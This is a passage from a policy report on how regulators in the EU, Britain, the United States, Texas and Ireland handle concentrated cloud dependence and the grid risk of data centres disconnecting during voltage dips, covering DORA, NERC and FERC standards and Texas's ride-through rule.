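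The EU and British rules both cover spare capacity to some extent. EU supervisors check whether a supplier's services can scale, and a British supplier can hardly keep disruption within a tolerable limit if its customers have nowhere to fail over to. But neither regime limits how full a zone may be, requires suppliers to publish how full their zones are, or sets the order in which customers get machines after a failure.

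The order could matter a great deal to everybody outside finance. Suppose a zone fails and its customers ask for 100 ordinary servers in the surviving zones, where only 60 are free. Banks want 40, hospitals and government bodies want 30, and AI companies want 30. The provider could serve them in three ways:

| Who gets priority | Banks (want 40) | Hospitals and government (want 30) | AI companies (want 30) |
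|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: equal shares | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Banks first | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| AI companies last | 34 | 26 | 0 |

A supplier that wanted to please its financial supervisors would choose the second row, and hospitals would get a third of what they need instead of 60%. Google did not do this in London, where it gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity. Still, a rule that protects only one sector creates an incentive to move the shortage to the others. Putting AI work last would serve both banks and hospitals fairly well, but neither the EU nor the British regime requires it.

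The supervisors have the least control over the grid. They can ask Google why its generators didn't start, but they have no authority over the utility whose cable failed or over an AI campus that disconnects from the same transmission network during a voltage dip.

A bank that divides its systems between Amazon and Google can't easily find out whether the two companies' buildings share a landlord or a substation, but regulators who oversee both can ask each company for its locations and compare them. Google told Reuters that the London failure happened at a "third-party facility". The British list, unlike the EU's, includes no company whose main business is leasing data centres, but the facility should still appear in Google's map of its own suppliers. Comparing the four companies' maps would be the most useful thing the regime could do about shared infrastructure, but whether the regulators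 plan to do so is not public.

### Hospitals, courts and government

The same outages hit services that no financial regulator looks after. The London outage may have disrupted remote court hearings, for instance, which IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) lists among its effects. Other laws cover some of this ground:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Hospitals and other larger providers must manage cyber and continuity risks and report serious incidents | Large health providers have similar duties under 2018 regulations |
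| Central government | Similar duties, but not for courts or parliaments | No equivalent statute; departments follow internal government policy |
| Cloud providers | Similar duties, supervised in the country of their main EU base | Lighter duties under the 2018 regulations |
| Data centre operators | Similar duties, supervised the same way | Critical national infrastructure since 2024; a 2025 bill adds legal duties |

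The EU's NIS2 directive covers more sectors than DORA. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late. It requires each hospital or cloud company to manage its own risks, including those from its suppliers. But no authority collects registers from every hospital in Europe to find out which cloud company most of them rely on. Financial supervisors did collect such registers, and used them to draw up DORA's list of 19 suppliers. The same companies might top a list for health, but that is currently a guess.

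Britain's 2018 regulations leave a larger gap, which the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to narrow. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would cover companies that manage other organisations' IT and data centres with at least one megawatt of capacity (ten, if a company runs the site only for itself). It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, giving health a regime similar to the one for finance. Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, is an example of why health might need this. After criminals attacked its systems in June 2024, the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

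That bill does not cover government departments. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) inquiry concluded in June that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies, including Microsoft and AWS, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". When Microsoft's email service failed in November, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said ministers had been unable to say how much the government spends on IT or with whom (Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026)). EU law requires banks to keep that information in their registers. Without it, the government can't tell which of its services would stop together or whether they share a region with AI companies.

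Members and staff of Parliament lost email and some other services that day, but the Commons chamber sat as planned and everything was back by 6 pm, according to an answer to an MP's question in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026). Parliament ran its own incident process and is now reviewing what happened. Its arrangements worked, partly because a debate needs very little software. A court that hears a prisoner by video link is more vulnerable to an outage, and neither NIS2 nor the British bill would oblige a regulator to examine its supplier.

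### The United States started in 1962

American bank regulators have long had much of the power that European regulators acquired last year. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine certain services that a company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies use this power to inspect large technology suppliers. They share the reports with the suppliers' client banks but not with the public.

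A rule that took effect in 2022 also requires a supplier to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that is likely to seriously disrupt their services for four hours or more. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. The London outage would have exceeded the four-hour threshold.

The United States has no list of critical suppliers, no published rules like Britain's six, and no process for assessing what would happen if one supplier failed every bank at once. In 2019 two members of Congress asked the council of American financial regulators to designate Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important, but it did not. The regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned banks, has had no power to examine suppliers since a temporary law expired in 2001.

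This makes the American position hard to assess. Outsiders cannot tell from the documents examiners publish how much the examiners know about Amazon's northern Virginia region, where a software fault in October 2025 stopped services on both sides of the Atlantic. The 1962 act does not cover services to hospitals and government bodies, because it applies only to services that banks contract for, just as DORA applies only to those that financial firms contract for.

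### The providers' case and the critics' case

Google has publicly welcomed the new regime. In *Contributing to U.K. financial sector resilience as a critical third party*, Google executives Manfra and Brady (2026) write that the company "wholeheartedly supports" the regulators' aim of building resilience across the sector, and that the regime complements the duties banks already have. Google sells to banks, so it has a commercial interest in accepting supervision. Manfra and Brady also stress the customer's duties, which suits Google because a bank that runs everything in one zone would then bear most of the blame if that zone fails.

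Past outages give that argument some support. Google customers with working copies in several London zones fared well, while the South Korean government lost its files in a data centre it ran itself. Rules that drove organisations back to running their own data centres could easily leave them worse off.

Critics in Parliament have mostly complained about delay in using powers that have existed since January 2025. In September 2025 the Treasury Committee's chair wrote to cloud companies to ask how they prepared for outages, including outages of the AI systems they host (Hillier, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, 2025). Amazon's failure came a month later, and the committee wrote to the Treasury the same day (Vixio, *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2025). A Treasury official then told MPs that designation would take about six months once the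 regulators had supplied a list (Financial Institutions News). In January 2026 the committee called for major AI and cloud companies to be designated by the end of the year (City AM, *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*). Its chair accused the government of "dragging its feet" (Hillier, *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*).

The EU took ten months from the start of its law to its first list, and Britain took eighteen. Both can fairly be called slow, but it is unclear whether moving faster would have prevented any failures. Amazon's fault was a timing error that its own engineers had missed, and an examiner would probably have missed it too. In London, a routine generator test led to the repair that exposed the flaw, so more tests of that kind would have led to more repairs and more days of exposure. A test with one feeder's breaker open might have caught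 the flaw, and an examiner could have prompted one by asking how the site behaves during maintenance.

The committee also wanted AI companies on the list, but none is on it so far. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) gives a reason to wait. In April the Bank judged that financial firms were not yet using more advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, though it expected the risk to grow. According to HSF Kramer, a review for the FCA forecasts that much of the critical infrastructure of finance will run on AI by 2030, and Hillier has said that a time may come to designate particular AI firms. Designating an AI company would help if banks came to depend on its models, but its training runs would still be outside the regime because they serve no bank.

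Of the 1,421 supplier failures the FCA has counted since 2021, only 64, or 4.5%, involved a cloud provider. That share probably understates the cloud's role, but it suggests that most supplier trouble at British financial firms starts outside the four cloud companies, with suppliers the Treasury has not designated. The Treasury has told MPs that it intends to designate only a few more.

Onwurah's more basic objection is that Britain's reliance on American technology companies is itself the danger, and that it keeps domestic alternatives from developing. Supervision doesn't reduce that reliance, and a bank might even take designation as an endorsement, despite the Treasury's disclaimer. Domestic suppliers would help if a foreign government ordered a cut-off or a company ignored British regulators. They would help much less in a power failure, since a British cloud company could rent space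 in the same building as Google and depend on the same cable.

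## Grid rules for data centres

The financial supervisors' powers don't extend to the grid, and until 2026 American grid regulators had little authority over data centres. Power stations have to set their protective equipment so that they stay connected through a brief dip in voltage, but no national rule required the same of data centres drawing as much power.

### Why large customers had no such duty

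NERC's reliability standards become legally binding in the United States once FERC approves them, but they apply only to companies on NERC's register. The register covers companies that generate power, transmit it, or plan and run the grid. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines were not on it when NERC drafted its spring 2026 alert.

NERC already had the legal authority to regulate data centres, because the Federal Power Act covers the grid's users as well as its owners and operators (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). But it had little reason to use that authority while customers were small and varied. A factory that disconnected mostly harmed itself, so planners tried to protect customers from blackouts and did not think of them as a possible cause.

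### Fourteen months from advice to a filing

NERC began with advice. A timeline by the consultancy ScottMadden dates its first alert on large customers, a Level 2 recommendation, to 9 September 2025. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked procedures for dealing with the risks. On 4 May 2026 NERC therefore issued a Level 3 alert, the highest level and one it seldom uses. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven steps:

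1. Collect detailed data on each computational site, including its UPS settings and whether it trains AI, serves users or mines cryptocurrency.
2. Work out how much of this load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and which faults could make many sites disconnect together.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Test new sites, where possible at full load, at no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
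5. Fix weaknesses on the utility's side so that ordinary faults don't cut sites off, and work with owners on ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with sites, and send them instructions when an emergency threatens.

Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing. The alert also placed no duties on data centres. The losses that utilities should prevent under its fifth step exclude "customer-initiated load reductions", NERC's own term for what happened in Virginia. For those, utilities need only work with owners "where possible".

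FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, gave NERC until 31 December to file a first set of standards and the criteria for registering data centres. NERC had already planned to finish by then, but FERC made the deadline binding because it wanted more certainty than a voluntary one offers. Six days after the order, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected in Virginia.

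NERC has met the deadline. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November. The standards are not binding until FERC approves them.

### What the first standards cover

The standards would apply to computational sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). In April, NERC had proposed thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026).

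The higher threshold could leave out a lot of load. In Virginia in 2024, the average connection point lost about 25 megawatts. NERC counts a whole site, which can have several connection points, so many of those sites would probably still have to register. But 40 neighbouring data centres of 40 megawatts each, all with the same UPS settings, could remove 1,600 megawatts of load at once without any of them having to register.

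Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises the three standards as they stood in August:

| Draft standard | Main duties |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Planners study each site before it connects. Owners report their settings, share of IT equipment and expected use, and update the data at least every 13 months. |
| CLO-002 | Sites supply operating data, stay in contact with grid operators and follow their instructions. |
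| CLO-003 | Recorders capture disturbances where the site meets the grid. Owners follow a set process when they change protection settings. |

Better recordings could resolve questions that the July 2026 event left open, such as whether the second wave of data centres reacted to low or high voltage. Planners could also use the data on expected use to estimate how much of the load that might disconnect is AI, although the public may never see that data.

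None of the three drafts sets a minimum dip that a site must withstand. An owner could comply with all three and still let the site disconnect from the grid after three dips in a minute, as long as planners knew about the setting. NERC left out technical details that were still evolving so that it could finish the first phase in 2026.

The second phase covers ride-through. NERC's working group on large loads has drafted a request for standards on voltage, frequency and how quickly a site returns after a fault, and it recommends adopting Texas's voltage rules nationally with some changes. FERC expects a workplan by 1 March 2027 and further standards during that year. Approval and a phase-in period would follow, so a national minimum is unlikely to be binding before 2028. In the meantime, regional operators are writing their own rules. PJM has filed a proposal with FERC, and so has MISO in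 the Midwest. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) describes the MISO proposal.

### Texas sets a minimum

Texas already has a ride-through rule. The state's utility commission approved it by five votes to none on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the minimum times for which a large computational site must stay connected:

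| Voltage where the site meets the grid | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 120% of normal | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

During a deep voltage dip, a site may draw much less from the grid while batteries power its servers. Once the voltage returns to 90% of normal, the site has two seconds to get back to at least 90% of its earlier demand.

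This rule would have covered most of the 2024 loss in Virginia. Each voltage dip lasted at most 66 milliseconds, less than half the shortest time in the table. The sites that disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours would have broken the two-second requirement. The later voltage rise to 107% of normal would not have exempted them.

However, Texas exempts sites that were already running on 14 November 2025, along with many whose owners had signed connection agreements by then. A Virginia rule with the same cutoff date would have exempted every site that disconnected in 2024. A site loses its exemption if the owner makes a large enough change to it. ERCOT (2026) says it may ask exempt sites that can't meet the standard to cut their power use at times.

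A site that fails to ride through a fault faces no immediate penalty, as Utility Dive notes. The owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out, so the weakness could persist for about a year. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk to the grid, it can order the site to disconnect until the owner shows that the site complies.

Nobody has published evidence of how a site built to the rule performs in a real fault. Cooper (2026) wrote in November, in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, that the first such sites were about to come online. He runs ON.energy, which develops power infrastructure and would benefit if other grids copied Texas.

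The rule may also end up in court. Industrial customers argue that ERCOT has no authority over people who only buy electricity. A lawyer for the commission answered that rules on home wiring affect homeowners without regulating them (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, whose members the rule doesn't affect, plans to sue if ERCOT extends such requirements to them.

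A separate Texas law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, lets grid operators cut power to new customers of 75 megawatts or more during shortages, when the operators would otherwise have to black out homes. Under the two measures, a data centre should stay connected through a fault that lasts a fraction of a second, but disconnect when an operator asks it to during a shortage that lasts for hours.

### Ireland limits the total

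Ireland relies more on a cap that its grid operator, EirGrid, sets on total data centre demand. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator also decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they request.

A ceiling still helps if an owner has misreported a setting or an engineer has misunderstood one, because it limits how much load can disconnect. Texas has no such protection if sites fail to perform as required. But Ireland's ceiling depends on the accuracy of the simulations behind it, and it excludes customers whose equipment might have worked properly. A small island grid has more reason to accept that drawback, since even a modest loss can disturb its frequency.

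### Solar inverters had the same fault

Solar plants have disconnected too easily before. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. The utilities' breakers cleared them normally, but solar plants producing nearly 1,200 megawatts stopped. Some of their inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, misread the disturbed voltage as a dangerous change in frequency. Others were set to stop at low voltage.

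NERC investigated, published guidance, and worked with manufacturers to change the settings. Many solar plants in Texas still dropped out in 2021 and 2022 after ordinary faults near Odessa. In 2023 FERC ordered mandatory standards in three instalments, and NERC filed the second in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2026). FERC approved the ride-through standard in July 2025, almost nine years after the California fire. In August 2026 a related project on detailed computer models was still on hold, according to Texas RE, which oversees NERC's standards in Texas.

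FERC's order on data centres came two years after the first large Virginia event, compared with seven years for solar. But load transfers grew much larger in those two years, so the shorter delay may not leave the grid any safer. The solar history is also a good reason to doubt that voluntary guidance will be enough.

Germany's experience with solar power shows that a badly designed rule can create the risk of many systems disconnecting at once. Its technical rules once required small solar systems to switch off if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. This was harmless while there were few such systems, but once there were many, a modest rise in frequency could have removed gigawatts of generation simultaneously. From 2012, owners had to change the settings on roughly 300,000 systems.

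A ride-through minimum could have the same effect if every data centre disconnected as soon as the rule allowed. Texas guards against this for frequency by requiring owners to set their protection as far beyond the minimum as the equipment allows. Sites with different equipment should then disconnect at different points.

The comparison with solar is too optimistic about owners' incentives. A solar plant earns nothing while its inverters are off, so its owner gains from better settings. A data centre loses little by switching to diesel for an afternoon, and its owner may feel safer doing so.

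### The owners' objections

In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), a response to the Texas draft, argued that sustained high voltage could wear out power supplies, corrupt stored data and even start fires. The trade group also said that cooling equipment, which contains large motors, behaves differently from servers and needs different rules. ERCOT accepted some of its requests:

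| Issue | What the coalition wanted | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage of 110–120% | Leave after 0.5 seconds, where the draft had 2 | 1 second |
| Voltage below 35% | Leave after 0.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Cooling equipment | Exempt it, or apply the rule to 70% of the site's load | May stop when voltage is below 35% |
| Lowest frequency to withstand | 57.5 hertz, where the draft had 57 | 57.5 hertz |
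| Cutoff date for exemptions | 30 June 2026 | 14 November 2025 |

The rule measures voltage where the site meets the grid, and a UPS sits between that point and the servers. Many UPS systems can convert all incoming power to direct current and back, which shields the servers from dips and surges. Operators often use a more efficient "eco" mode that passes grid power straight through, which protects the servers only if the UPS switches out of it quickly enough. So part of the conflict is about who pays for better equipment and the electricity it wastes.

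The Texas Blockchain Council told Webb that compliance would cost its members, who include cryptocurrency miners, $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100-megawatt site. The council opposed the rule, and mines often have less backup equipment than ordinary data centres, so the figure may be too high for a site that already has a UPS throughout.

The coalition also defended counting dips, because several dips can mean that a transformer or cable in the local network is failing. ERCOT's draft banned schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips, if the site should have ridden through each one. The coalition wanted an exception for schemes that take account of the utility's attempts to restore a line. The exception would have been reasonable if utilities published the schedules for those attempts, as the AWS engineer Savalia proposes.

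### Whether the risk moves indoors

Staying connected during a short dip has very little effect on the services inside a data centre. A site that rode through all six dips in 2024 and took the full two seconds to return each time would have used its batteries for about 12 seconds, or 4% of a five-minute charge. Switching to diesel for hours relies on generators that sometimes fail, as they did in London, so a bank's servers would probably have been safer on the grid.

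A site that stays connected loses its head start if the dips are the beginning of a blackout. Its owner can recover some of that time by starting the generators early and idling them while the site still draws from the grid, because the Texas rule applies to the site's demand and not to whether its generators are running.

High voltage is a more serious worry, because the site has to keep drawing power for up to a second at a voltage that could damage its equipment. Cooling is another, since a brief dip can stop the chillers, as happened in the Netherlands. A site that keeps its servers running through a dip can satisfy the Texas rule and still lose them to heat an hour or two later, so owners would need to test that their pumps and chillers restart, as well as that their UPS switches back to grid power.

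ERCOT's power to disconnect a site could shift much more risk onto the services inside. A disconnected data centre that hosts hospital records would have to run on generators or move its customers elsewhere, possibly for weeks, because its UPS settings had failed a test. ERCOT can use this power only when it sees an imminent risk, and it would presumably hesitate to cut off a hospital's supplier. But the rule classifies sites by size and type of equipment, not by the importance of the work they do.

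The interests of the grid and the owner differ most at AI training sites like Microsoft's in Atlanta, where the AI chips have no uninterruptible power supply. A new Texas site with the same design would probably struggle to recover 90% of its load within two seconds of a deep voltage dip, because its chips might have shut down. To do so, its owner would have to buy batteries that the training job barely needs, mainly to protect other grid users.
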